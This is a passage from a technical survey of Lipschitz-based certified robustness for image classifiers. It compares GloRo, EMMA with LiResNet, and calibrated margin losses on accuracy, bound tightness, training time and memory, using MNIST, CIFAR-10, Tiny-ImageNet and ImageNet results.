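| Randomized smoothing | 97.4 (98.8) | 59.1 (99.0) | 64.2 (74.1) | 16.9 (23.4) |

GloRo certified more images than KW and BCP in all four settings. The margin was largest on MNIST at radius 1.58, almost 15 percentage points over BCP, and smallest on MNIST at radius 0.3, 1.7 points over KW. GloRo also had higher clean accuracy than either method. Compared with ordinary training, it lost 8.7 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.4 on Tiny-ImageNet.

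The certificates may have missed some robust images. The CIFAR-10 network classified 69.2% of images correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the certified 58.4% and 69.2%. On MNIST at radius 1.58, the range is wider, from 62.8% to 81.9%.

Besides comparing GloRo with KW and BCP, the paper lists results in an appendix for two methods that build networks from orthogonal layers, BCOP and Cayley. Their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 are 58.7% and 59.1%, slightly above GloRo's 58.4%. Leino and colleagues warn that these figures come from the original papers, which used different networks and data preparation, so differences of less than a point mean little. Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training also trains against a global bound, but its certified accuracy in the same list is 38.1%, 20 points below GloRo's.

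The later paper *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives a different figure for the CIFAR-10 network, 60.0%, with the same clean accuracy of 77.0%. The number probably comes from the GloRo library's page, where Leino and colleagues list it as an updated result that may surpass the original paper's. All of these results are now historical, and current work, such as LipNeXt by Hu and colleagues, trains much larger networks and keeps their weights orthogonal.

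### MinMax activations

The GloRo networks in the table use MinMax activations instead of ReLU. MinMax groups a layer's outputs into pairs and sorts each pair, so (5, −3) becomes (−3, 5). ReLU would turn the same pair into (5, 0), and any small change to the −3 would disappear. Both activations have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but MinMax preserves the size of small changes.

An ordinary network can make up for the slope that ReLU removes by making later layers steeper. In a GloRo network, the loss keeps the Lipschitz bound K small, and steeper layers raise K, which makes certification harder. MinMax lets the network use more of the slope that the bound already allows, which can produce larger margins for the same K.

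Leino and colleagues also trained ReLU versions. The table compares their better ReLU result in each setting with the MinMax result. The times are for the same networks.

| Dataset and radius | Certified accuracy, ReLU | Certified accuracy, MinMax | Seconds per epoch, ReLU | Seconds per epoch, MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.6% | 95.7% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 51.9% | 62.8% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
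| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 51.0% | 58.4% | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 15.6% | 22.4% | 13.7 | 40.3 |

Most of GloRo's lead on CIFAR-10 depends on using the MinMax activation. With ReLU, it certified 51.0% of the test images, almost the same as KW's 50.9% and BCP's 51.3%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ReLU version scored 4.5 points below BCP, although the paper states that ReLU GloRo networks match or outperform both KW and BCP. Comparing the MinMax version with these methods is still fair in one respect, because GloRo can use any activation with a known Lipschitz constant, while KW and BCP are designed for ReLU and would need substantial changes to use another activation.

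The paper calls the overhead of MinMax slight, but the time per epoch doubled on CIFAR-10 and almost tripled on Tiny-ImageNet. The two versions also used different batch sizes and training radii, which may account for some of the increase. The choice of loss affected certified accuracy less than the choice of activation did. Replacing plain cross-entropy with GloRo-TRADES in the ReLU networks added between 0 and 2.4 points.

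### How small the bounds became

GloRo training reduced the Lipschitz bounds by several orders of magnitude. To check how tight each bound was, Leino and colleagues searched for the steepest slope in each network. Starting from 100 random pairs of test images, they moved both images in each pair for 7,500 gradient steps to maximise the change in margin per unit of distance. The true Lipschitz constant must lie between the largest slope they found and the computed bound. They also ran a similar search within the ball around each of 100 random test images and averaged the local slopes.

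| Dataset and training | Global bound | Steepest slope found | Average local slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, GloRo (ε = 1.58) | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 12 million | 1,100 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary | 22 million | 360 | 40.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

With a bound of 15.8, a certificate at 36/255 needs a margin of about 2.2, compared with more than a million for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. GloRo training made the network's function less steep and the bound more accurate. The steepest slope found in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about a ten-thousandth of its bound, while the figure was 70% for the CIFAR-10 GloRo network and 83% for the MNIST one.

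On Tiny-ImageNet it was only 47%. The bound may be looser there, but the search is also harder in images with more pixels and may have missed steeper places. Leino and colleagues estimate that replacing the bound with the slope the search found would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. The true constant can't be lower than that slope, so calculating the global constant perfectly would add roughly six points at most. Leino and colleagues suggest that more rounds of power iteration during training might also tighten the bound.

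The average local slopes are smaller still, between 6% and 35% of the global bound in the GloRo networks. In principle, a network can avoid this gap. For any set of images that a two-class network can certify with local constants, Leino and colleagues construct another function that certifies them all with a global one. The function's sign gives the class, and its magnitude is the input's distance to the nearest boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier, divided by ε. Its slope never exceeds 1/ε, and every image in the set lies at least ε from the boundary, so the margins are large enough to certify them all. The proof doesn't show that training can find such a function, and the measured gap suggests that it had not. Even so, GloRo with its global bound certified more images than BCP did with local ones.

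### Training time and memory

GloRo took much less time per epoch than KW or BCP but trained for more epochs. Multiplying the two gives the total training time:

| Dataset and radius | Ordinary | GloRo | KW | BCP | GloRo as a share of BCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.3 s × 100 = 30 s | 0.9 s × 500 = 7.5 min | 66.9 s × 100 = 1.9 h | 44.8 s × 300 = 3.7 h | 3% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 0.9 s × 42 = 38 s | 3.7 s × 300 = 18.5 min | 138.1 s × 60 = 2.3 h | 43.4 s × 60 = 43 min | 43% |
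| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 1.8 s × 115 = 3.5 min | 6.9 s × 800 = 92 min | 516.8 s × 60 = 8.6 h | 47.5 s × 200 = 2.6 h | 58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 10.7 s × 58 = 10 min | 40.3 s × 800 = 9.0 h | out of memory | 798.8 s × 102 = 22.6 h | 40% |

GloRo's total training time was at most half of BCP's in three of the four settings, but 58% of it on CIFAR-10, although Leino and colleagues claim that it was never more than half. Each epoch on CIFAR-10 was about seven times as fast with GloRo, but training took four times as many epochs. Leino and colleagues attribute the extra epochs to their larger batches, which mean fewer weight updates per epoch.

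Leino and colleagues also describe GloRo's computational requirements as closer to those of ordinary training than to those of KW or BCP. Each epoch took three to four times as long as in ordinary training, but total training took about 27 times as long on CIFAR-10 and about 52 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. This is partly because ordinary training stopped automatically when it converged, while GloRo ran for a fixed number of epochs because its schedules for the learning rate, ε and λ depended on that number. These totals exclude the trial runs used to choose the settings.

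GloRo's clearest advantage was in memory use. On CIFAR-10 it used 3.6 MB per image in the batch, compared with 2.5 MB for ordinary training, 12.7 MB for BCP and 100.9 MB for KW. On Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo used 10.4 MB per image and BCP used 715.2 MB. At those rates, a batch of 512 Tiny-ImageNet images would take about 5 GB with GloRo and 366 GB with BCP. The measurements are not fully comparable because GloRo ran in TensorFlow and the other methods ran in PyTorch, which manages memory differently, but this is unlikely to explain the almost 70-fold gap on Tiny-ImageNet.

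### Certification time and randomized smoothing

GloRo certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds. BCP took 5.8 seconds, KW about 42 minutes, and randomized smoothing 36,845.5 seconds (more than ten hours), which is about 92,000 times as long as GloRo. But training for smoothing takes about as much compute as ordinary training, because the only change is to add noise to the images.

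Smoothing certified 64.2% of the CIFAR-10 images, 5.8 points more than GloRo, and did better on MNIST at radius 0.3. GloRo did better on MNIST at radius 1.58 and on Tiny-ImageNet. These results don't support a general ranking of the two methods by certified accuracy, although Leino and colleagues write that smoothing typically outperforms GloRo.

GloRo's certificates are also stronger than smoothing's, because they involve no sampling and so have no sampling error. At smoothing's usual error rate of 0.1%, a test set of 10,000 images could contain up to about ten false certificates on average. For applications where the global bound certifies too few inputs, Leino and colleagues suggest keeping a slower method as a fallback. On CIFAR-10 the fallback could add at most 10.8 points of certified accuracy, because the GloRo network classified only 69.2% of the test images correctly under attack.

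## EMMA: pushing every rival class away at once

The 2021 GloRo networks had at most eight convolutional layers, and the largest of their datasets had 200 classes. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu and colleagues set out to certify deeper networks on more classes. They replaced the GloRo loss with EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), which pushes all the rival classes away from the correct one in the same training step. They also designed LiResNet, a network whose Lipschitz bound stays fairly tight when many layers are stacked. Their best-known results use both changes, but one contributes much more than the other.

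### One rival at a time

The ⊥ logit is a maximum over the rival classes, so only the rival that attains the maximum gets the extra push from the ⊥ term. The others get only the ordinary cross-entropy push, which is weaker because ⊥ takes up part of the probability.

The GloRo loss can penalize one rival class much more than another that is nearly as close. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 3.0 and two rivals have 2.4 and 2.35, each with a margin bound of 2, and ε is 0.5. The rivals could reach 3.4 and 3.35, so they block the certificate almost equally. But the derivative of the loss is 0.57 for the first rival's logit and only 0.15 for the second's. If the next update lowers the first rival's logit slightly more than the second's, the second sets the ⊥ logit instead and the two derivatives swap. Training then lowers the rivals' logits in turn, and while one falls, another may rise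 again.

Hu and colleagues tracked which rival class set the ⊥ logit for each training input. During the first 100 epochs, the rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of inputs in Tiny-ImageNet, compared with about 10% in CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet should have more changes because each input has 199 rivals instead of nine. The changes aren't necessarily harmful, since a rival also changes when training has successfully pushed the previous one away, so testing for harm requires comparing trained networks.

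Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction between the two losses in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. GloRo enlarges the margin over the runner-up, while EMMA adjusts the logits of all the incorrect classes before computing the cross-entropy.

### The EMMA loss

Let y be the correct class, and let K_yi be the Lipschitz bound for its margin over rival i. EMMA first computes the radius to which the network can currently certify the input against each rival:

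κ_i = (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / K_yi.

This number is negative if the rival has the higher logit. EMMA then clips it to the range from 0 to ε:

ε_i = min(max(κ_i, 0), ε).

Finally, it adds ε_i·K_yi to the logit of every rival, leaves the correct class's logit alone and applies ordinary cross-entropy. In terms of margins, the loss is

loss = log(1 + Σ e^{−(f_y − f_i − ε_i·K_yi)}),

where the sum runs over all the rivals.

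A perturbation of size ε_i can reduce the margin over rival i by at most ε_i·K_yi. The shifted logits therefore represent a worst case for each rival separately, and EMMA never constructs an adversarial image. A single perturbation usually could not produce all these worst cases at once, because a direction that shrinks the margin over one rival may widen it over another.

EMMA needs the label, so it works only in training. Afterwards, the network certifies inputs with the same margin condition as any other GloRo network. If every ε_i were equal to ε, the loss would be Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training with a separate bound for each pair of classes. EMMA instead sets each ε_i to the radius that the network has already reached against that rival, so ε_i increases as the radius grows, up to ε.

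In the three-class example used for the GloRo loss, the correct class has a logit of 3.0, the rivals have 2.4 and 1.8, both bounds are 2 and ε is 0.5. The certified radii are 0.3 and 0.6, which clipping turns into 0.3 and 0.5. EMMA adds 0.6 to the first rival and 1.0 to the second, so the shifted logits are 3.0 and 2.8. The loss is

log(1 + e^0 + e^{−0.2}) = log(1 + 1 + 0.819) ≈ 1.04.

The table compares the derivatives of four losses for this input. A positive derivative means that the update lowers the quantity.

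| Loss | Value | Correct logit | First rival's logit | Second rival's logit | First rival's bound | Second rival's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.62 | −0.46 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| GloRo cross-entropy | 1.21 | −0.70 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 1.20 | −0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| EMMA | 1.04 | −0.65 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

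EMMA pushes the second rival about three times as hard as GloRo does, and it also lowers that rival's bound, which the GloRo loss ignores. But it pushes less on the first rival, the only one that blocks the certificate, so GloRo's narrower focus may be the better choice for an input with one clear rival. EMMA helps more when several rivals have similar logits. With rival logits of 2.4 and 2.35, for example, it shifts both to exactly 3.0 and gives each the same derivative, 0.33.

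### Why the clipped radius is a constant in the gradient

When the program computes the gradient, it treats ε_i as a fixed number, although ε_i depends on the logits and the bound. Without this step, EMMA would not train the network on the rivals that matter most. If κ_i lies between 0 and ε, then ε_i equals κ_i, and the amount added to the rival's logit is exactly the margin:

ε_i·K_yi = f_y − f_i.

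The shifted logit always equals the correct class's logit, so the rival's term in the loss is e^0 = 1. A small change in the weights changes the margin and the added amount equally, so the term stays at 1. Differentiating through ε_i would therefore give a gradient of zero for every rival that the network beats but cannot yet certify against.

With ε_i fixed at its current value, the gradient is no longer zero. In the example, the program treats the first rival's term as e^{−(f_y − f_1 − 0.3·K_y1)}, which falls when the margin grows or the bound shrinks. After the update, the certified radius might be 0.32. The next step uses 0.32 as the constant, and the process repeats until the radius reaches ε.

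The direction of this push is also the right one. The certified radius is the margin m_i = f_y − f_i divided by the bound, so by the quotient rule its gradient is

∇κ_i = (∇m_i − κ_i·∇K_yi) / K_yi.

EMMA increases the expression in brackets when it holds ε_i fixed at κ_i, so for a rival in this range, gradient descent on EMMA is gradient ascent on the certified radius. GloRo instead multiplies the gradient of the bound by the full ε. In the example, this gives the bound a weight of 0.5 relative to the margin, while the quotient rule gives 0.3, so GloRo puts more weight on shrinking the bound than the fastest increase in the radius requires.

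As a side effect, the loss can fail to reflect progress. A rival class's term stays at 1 while the certified radius against that class grows from 0 to ε, so anyone monitoring training should track certified accuracy as well as the loss.

### What the loss does to different inputs

The table shows three inputs with the same bounds and ε as before. The first logit in each row belongs to the correct class.

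| Input | Logits | Certified radii | Clipped radii | Shifted rival logits | EMMA loss | Derivative for the correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 2.4, 3.0, 1.8 | −0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0.3 | 3.0, 2.4 | 1.34 | −0.74 |
| Partly certified | 3.0, 2.4, 1.8 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.5 | 3.0, 2.8 | 1.04 | −0.65 |
| Fully certified | 4.0, 2.4, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3.4, 2.8 | 0.62 | −0.46 |

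For the misclassified input, the clipped radius against the winning rival is 0, so EMMA adds nothing to that rival's logit. The rival's term is then the same as in ordinary cross-entropy, and the loss does not act on the bound between the two classes. EMMA therefore trains the network to classify the input correctly before training it to be robust there. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit is −0.74, almost twice the −0.39 that GloRo gives on the same input.

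In a newly initialized network, the logits are nearly equal, so the clipped radii are close to zero and EMMA's loss starts close to ordinary cross-entropy. GloRo-TRADES needs a schedule for λ to get a similarly gradual start, whereas EMMA adjusts automatically for each input and rival class.

In the partly certified input, the first rival class is still in the range where the update increases the certified radius. The second has passed ε, so the loss treats it as Lipschitz-margin training would, and its term falls below 1 as the margin grows.

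For the fully certified input, every clipped radius equals ε and every term is below 1. The loss never stops pushing the rival classes away, but the push weakens as the margins increase. As with the GloRo loss, if the bounds are true, a value below log 2 proves that the input is correctly classified and certified, because any rival against which the certificate fails contributes a term of at least 1.

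EMMA constrains the scale of the last layer less than GloRo does. Multiplying that layer by ten raises the GloRo loss of the partly certified input but lowers its EMMA loss from 1.04 to 0.76. The first rival's term stays at 1, so the decrease comes entirely from the second rival, against which the input is already certified. Misclassified inputs keep the scale from growing without limit, because the same change raises their loss, from 1.34 to about 6.0 for the one in the table. This effect weakens as the network misclassifies fewer training inputs, but Lipschitz networks usually misclassify many.

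### Why EMMA needs no extra gradient pass

Everything in the EMMA formula is available after a GloRo network's usual forward pass, which produces the logits and, through power iteration, the Lipschitz bound for the layers below the last. EMMA then only has to subtract, divide and clip one number for each rival class. The backward pass is the usual one, and it doesn't have to differentiate the division because ε_i is a constant. EMMA therefore uses one backward pass per update, the same as GloRo.

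The number of classes adds some work because EMMA needs the length of w_y − w_i for every rival class i, where y is the correct class and w_i is the weight vector of class i in the last layer. GloRo needs the same lengths, but with the predicted class in place of y. A program can get them all from one matrix multiplication, since the squared length of a difference follows from the lengths of the two vectors and their dot product. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 inputs to the last layer, this takes about 2 billion multiplications, done once for the whole batch. An ordinary ResNet-50 uses about twice as many to classify one ImageNet photograph.

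Searching for actual adversarial examples would take far more computation. Ten steps towards each of Tiny-ImageNet's 199 rival classes would require 1,990 gradient passes before the update. EMMA replaces these searches with 199 short calculations for each image.

### LiResNet

A better loss doesn't help much if the Lipschitz bound is loose, and in deep networks the usual way of adding layers makes it very loose. Most deep image classifiers use residual blocks, which compute

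r(x) = x + g(x),

where g, the residual branch, typically contains two or more convolutions with an activation between them. The block passes its input straight through and adds a correction, which makes long stacks of blocks much easier to train.

If K is a Lipschitz bound for g, the simplest bound for the block x + g(x) is 1 + K. When two inputs are a distance d apart, their g(x) terms differ by at most K·d, so the outputs differ by at most (1 + K)·d. They differ by this much only if g stretches the change in input by the full factor K and keeps its direction. If g reverses the direction, the changes in x and g(x) partly cancel. For g(x) = −x/2, the bound is 1.5 but the true constant is 0.5.

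The formula also gives the loss a poor way to improve the bound. The bound can never fall below 1, so training can tighten it only by shrinking the branch, and a block with no branch just returns its input unchanged.

A direct calculation for the whole block would avoid this problem, but power iteration works on a single linear map. The activation inside an ordinary residual branch makes the block's slope vary from input to input, so there is no one matrix whose spectral norm the program could compute. Hu and colleagues solved this by making the branch linear. In LiResNet, short for Linear ResNet, the branch is one convolution, and the activation comes after the addition. If W is the matrix of the convolution, the block before its activation is

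x + Wx = (I + W)x,

where I is the identity matrix. Power iteration on I + W gives the spectral norm of the two parts together, including any cancellation between them.

The program can run the two parts as a single convolution, because the identity is also a convolution. For example, a filter on a one-dimensional signal might multiply the left neighbour by 0.2, the value itself by −0.1 and the right neighbour by 0.3. Adding the input back gives the filter (0.2, 0.9, 0.3), which differs only in the middle weight. In an image layer with several channels, the program adds 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. For a 3 × 3 convolution with 512 channels, this changes 512 of about 2.4 million weights.

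The combined bound is also tighter for the same filter. On a long signal, the spectral norm of the branch is 0.6, so the simple bound for the block is 1.6, while the spectral norm of the combined filter is 1.4. Because bounds multiply across blocks, over 12 such blocks the simple bound grows to about 281 and the combined one to about 57. A certificate based on the simple bound would therefore need a margin about five times as large.

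After the merging, a LiResNet block is a convolution followed by an activation. An ordinary convolutional layer could represent the same function, but the LiResNet block has an advantage in training. When the weights in W start small, the block is close to the identity, so its singular values are all near 1 and signals pass through almost unchanged. A plain convolution with small weights would shrink its input, and a long stack of them would leave very little signal. The activation after each block keeps the whole network from collapsing into a single linear map.

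Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, divide the network into four parts. A single convolution turns the image into feature maps, a backbone of residual blocks processes them, one or two layers flatten the result into a vector, and a final layer produces the logits. Their standard version has 12 blocks with 512 channels each.

Blocks with tighter bounds did not remove the limit on depth. Hu and colleagues report that adding blocks beyond about a dozen brought diminishing returns, and that a network of that size still could not fully fit the CIFAR-10 training images. They suspect that the remaining looseness builds up across the blocks, so that the loss restrains a very deep network more than it should. If each block's share of the bound were 5% too high, for example, the product would be about 80% too high after 12 blocks and more than four times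 as high as it should be after 30. Their experiments do not test this hypothesis directly, but it is plausible because even exact bounds for single blocks can multiply to a loose bound for the network.

### How much of the improvement comes from the loss

To isolate the effect of EMMA, Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet with GloRo-TRADES and with EMMA. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 for both, along with Leino and colleagues' 2021 result and LiResNet's best result, which also used training images from a diffusion model.

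| Dataset | GloRo, 2021 | LiResNet with GloRo-TRADES | LiResNet with EMMA | LiResNet with EMMA and generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 58.4% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | not tested | 37.3% | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 22.4% | 28.8% | 30.3% | 33.6% |

EMMA added 0.1 of the 11.6 points gained on CIFAR-10 between the 2021 result and the best LiResNet figure (less than 1%), and 1.5 of the 11.2 points gained on Tiny-ImageNet (about 13%). Switching from the 2021 networks to LiResNet, with GloRo-TRADES for both, added 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. Some of that may come from other differences between the two papers' training set-ups, so these figures are upper estimates of the architecture's effect. The results in the last column are another 3.7 and 3.3 points higher, probably mostly because of the generated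 images.

EMMA's gain grows with the number of classes, as the changing-rival explanation predicts. It rises from 0.1 points with 10 classes to 0.5 with 100 and 1.5 with 200. The rival also changed far more often on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. But these are only three datasets, and they differ in more than the number of classes. Tiny-ImageNet has larger images, and models are much less accurate on it. A cleaner test would train models on subsets of one dataset with different numbers of classes.

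The smallest differences are also too small to interpret. Each dataset has 10,000 test images, so 0.1 points is ten images. If two networks disagreed about 10% of the images, the random choice of test images would give their difference a standard error of about 0.3 points. By that measure, the CIFAR-10 gain is indistinguishable from zero, the CIFAR-100 gain is uncertain, and the Tiny-ImageNet gain is well outside sampling error. Results also vary slightly with the random seed used in training, and measuring that variation requires several runs. The ablations in the follow-up paper cannot be used to estimate it, because Hu and colleagues report only one figure for each setting, without error bars.

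Even so, EMMA is a reasonable default. It adds no gradient pass, and its measured effect was positive on all three datasets and largest on the one with the most classes. But the results don't support crediting the loss with the jump in certified accuracy that accompanied it.

### The first ImageNet result

In 2023 Hu and colleagues reported the first fast deterministic certificates for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. LiResNet, trained without generated images, classified 45.6% of the test images correctly and certified 35.0% at a radius of 36/255. The certificate held for about three-quarters of the images it classified correctly. Clean accuracy was the larger limitation, since an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet correctly. The comparisons between EMMA and GloRo-TRADES above cover at most 200 classes, so they can't be used to determine how much EMMA contributed with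 1,000.

The result extended deterministic certification to a larger scale. As Hu and colleagues point out, randomized smoothing takes so long for each image that researchers usually test it on only 1% of the ImageNet validation set. A Lipschitz network can certify the full set.

However, the radius is small for images of this size. A 224 × 224 photograph has about 150,000 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation of 36/255 spread evenly over them would change each value by less than a tenth of one of its 255 steps. Work on smoothing more often uses a radius of 1. Hu and colleagues reported in their 2026 LipNeXt paper that a LiResNet trained for that radius classified 18.8% of the images correctly and certified only 14.2%.

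In the same paper, a LiResNet with 51 million weights took 5.3 minutes per epoch to train on ImageNet, on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. Hu and colleagues had to train it with 32-bit numbers because the faster 16-bit format, bfloat16, occasionally caused numerical overflow.

The group later raised the 35.0% to 38.3% with extra orthogonal layers and generated images. LipNeXt, which has up to 2 billion weights and still uses EMMA for training, reached 41.2% in 2026.

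## Losses that control how far margins are pushed

EMMA spreads the push over all the rival classes, but as in GloRo, cross-entropy determines how strong the push is at each distance from the decision boundary. Three later losses control more directly how far training moves the boundary from the inputs. The Calibrated Lipschitz-Margin Loss (CLL) fixes how steeply the loss rises for inputs near the boundary, certified radius maximization (CRM) rewards the certified radius itself, and logit annealing stops pushing inputs whose margins are already large.

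### Offset and temperature

Many Lipschitz networks consist entirely of layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In such a 1-Lipschitz network, √2 is a valid bound for every margin, and training cannot change it. A required radius therefore corresponds to a fixed margin, which can appear in the loss as a constant. Prach and Lampert introduced a loss of this kind in 2022. It subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's logit, divides all the logits by a temperature T, applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by T. For two classes and a margin m, this gives

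loss = T · log(1 + e^{−(m − ξ)/T}).

The size of the loss's derivative with respect to the margin m determines how strongly training pushes an input's margin up. It is close to 1 for margins well below ξ, falls to one half at m = ξ, and approaches zero as m increases further. A lower temperature T makes this drop steeper. As T approaches zero, the loss becomes max(0, ξ − m), which pushes all margins below ξ equally hard and has no effect on those above it. With T = 1 and ξ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

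Lai and colleagues use T = 0.75 and ξ = 2 in most of their experiments. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of 2 certifies a radius of 1.41, ten times the usual test radius of 36/255, so this loss keeps increasing an input's margin long after the input passes the test radius.

### Why GloRo does not control slack

*Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) studies how losses treat training inputs that lie closer than ε to the decision boundary. Slack is a loss's tolerance for such inputs. When slack is high, an input this close adds little to the loss, so the boundary can stay smooth, but when slack is low it adds much more, and the boundary has to bend around it.

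In the GloRo loss, the slack depends on the Lipschitz bound K. For a two-class network with ε = 0.15 and K = 2, an input on the decision boundary has a GloRo loss of 1.21 and an input certified at exactly ε has a loss of 1.01, so the loss barely distinguishes them. If K were 46, the losses would be 6.9 and 0.69. But the GloRo loss pushes K down most strongly when inputs remain uncertified, and a lower K further weakens the penalty for leaving them uncertified. The slack is therefore a by-product of K's final value, which is unknown until training ends.

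Adding a fixed temperature to the GloRo loss does not help. If the logits are all multiplied by s, training can divide the last layer by s, which leaves the scaled logits, their bounds and the loss unchanged. Losch and colleagues varied s on CIFAR-10 and found no effect on the Lipschitz constant of the scaled logits and little or none on accuracy. A temperature does work in a 1-Lipschitz network, because its last layer cannot grow to compensate.

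### The calibrated loss

CLL measures the margin as a distance in the input space. Let r be the margin divided by K, which is the certified radius for a correctly classified input and negative for a misclassified one. For two classes, the loss is

loss = log(1 + e^{(ε − r)/σ}) + λK², where σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

The user chooses p, the probability that the loss assigns to the correct class for an input on the decision boundary. A smaller p means less slack. With ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, σ is about 0.022. Apart from the small λ term, the loss is then 6.9 on the boundary, 0.69 at radius ε and 0.001 at radius 2ε. These values don't depend on K, so rescaling the last layer no longer affects this part of the loss. The λ term stops K from growing without limit, and on CIFAR-10 any λ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ gave good results.

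With more classes, CLL computes a radius r_i against each rival i from that pair's own bound. The multiclass formula also doubles the offset:

loss = log(1 + Σ e^{(2ε − r_i)/σ}) + λK².

The published formula for σ only works for p below 0.5, but Losch and colleagues report runs with p up to 0.8. Their numbers fit if p is replaced by p/2. For ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, this gives 1/σ = 10.6, the value they report, while the formula as printed gives 9.2.

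A network trained with CLL can have a very large K, because a certificate depends only on the ratio of the margin to K. One of Losch and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks ended with K = 709. A more informative number is 1/σ, the Lipschitz constant of the scaled logits that enter the softmax, which limits how sharply the model's output can change between neighbouring inputs. GloRo doesn't scale its logits, so its value is K. A low value forces the model to be smooth, and Losch and colleagues argue that this is why GloRo networks lose accuracy.

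### What CLL changed in experiments

Losch and colleagues first compared the losses on two moons, a set of points in the plane forming two interlocking crescents. They left a gap of exactly 0.3 between the classes, so a perfect classifier could certify every point at a radius of 0.15. A seven-layer network trained with CLL at p = 10⁻¹² reached 100% certified accuracy. The same network trained with GloRo left some points inside the margin, and its boundary became almost straight at larger values of ε. When they raised p to 0.25, CLL produced nearly the same result as GloRo, which supports the explanation that slack caused the difference. They also trained nine 1-Lipschitz networks with 3 to 25 layers using an older margin loss, and none exceeded 90%.

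The table shows their results on photographs for networks with the same layers. The CLL figures are averages over nine runs. The last column gives the steepest slope found by search as a share of the computed bound.

| Dataset and network | Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Slope found / bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | GloRo (rerun) | 77.4% | 59.6% | 24.8% | 71% |
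| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | CLL | 77.6% | 61.4% | 29.1% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | GloRo (2021 figure) | 77.0% | 58.4% | not reported | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | CLL | 77.6% | 61.3% | 27.7% | 78% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 layers | GloRo (rerun) | 39.5% | 23.9% | 9.0% | 53% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 layers | CLL | 39.8% | 25.9% | 10.7% | 64% |

CLL added about two points at 36/255 in both comparisons with rerun networks, without reducing clean accuracy. The 2.9-point gain on the eight-layer network is less reliable because it shrinks to 1.3 points against the updated GloRo result of 60.0%.

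The evidence that larger Lipschitz constants caused these gains is mixed. The CLL networks had larger constants than the reruns: 11.6 compared with 7.4 on CIFAR-10, and 10.6 compared with 3.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. But the original GloRo networks with the same layers had even larger constants, 15.8 and 12.5, and certified fewer images than the CLL networks. Data preparation may explain part of this, since scaling the inputs changes the constant by the same factor.

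CLL also improved most of the 1-Lipschitz networks that Losch and colleagues retrained. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 62.6% to 64.2% for a 20-layer network and from 64.4% to 65.9% for an 85-layer one. The exception was SLL, which scored 65.8% with its original loss and 65.5% with CLL. SLL already used the loss with an offset and a temperature. Losch and colleagues explain that CLL generalizes that loss and has similar properties when K is fixed. For 1-Lipschitz networks, an offset and a well-chosen temperature therefore seem to provide most of the benefit. CLL matters more when K can change during training.

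Slack also lets users trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, raising p from 0.01 to 0.8 lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 68%, while certified accuracy peaked at 61.9% at p = 0.4. On Tiny-ImageNet, with ε = 1.0 and p = 0.025 in training, CLL certified 25.3% of the images at 36/255 and 13.8% at 108/255. A 1-Lipschitz network with nine times as many weights certified slightly fewer, 24.7% and 13.4%. A training step with CLL takes about as much computation as one with GloRo, because both use five rounds of power iteration and CLL adds no gradient pass.

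### Maximizing the certified radius directly

CLL uses the radius inside a classification loss. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues added a separate reward for a larger radius. They object that earlier losses mostly enlarge the margin between logits rather than the distance from the input to the boundary.

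CRM starts from the same radii κ_i as EMMA, one for each rival. The smallest of them depends on one rival at a time and is not differentiable where two rivals tie, so CRM replaces it with a smooth version:

R = −(1/t) · log Σ e^{−t·κ_i}.

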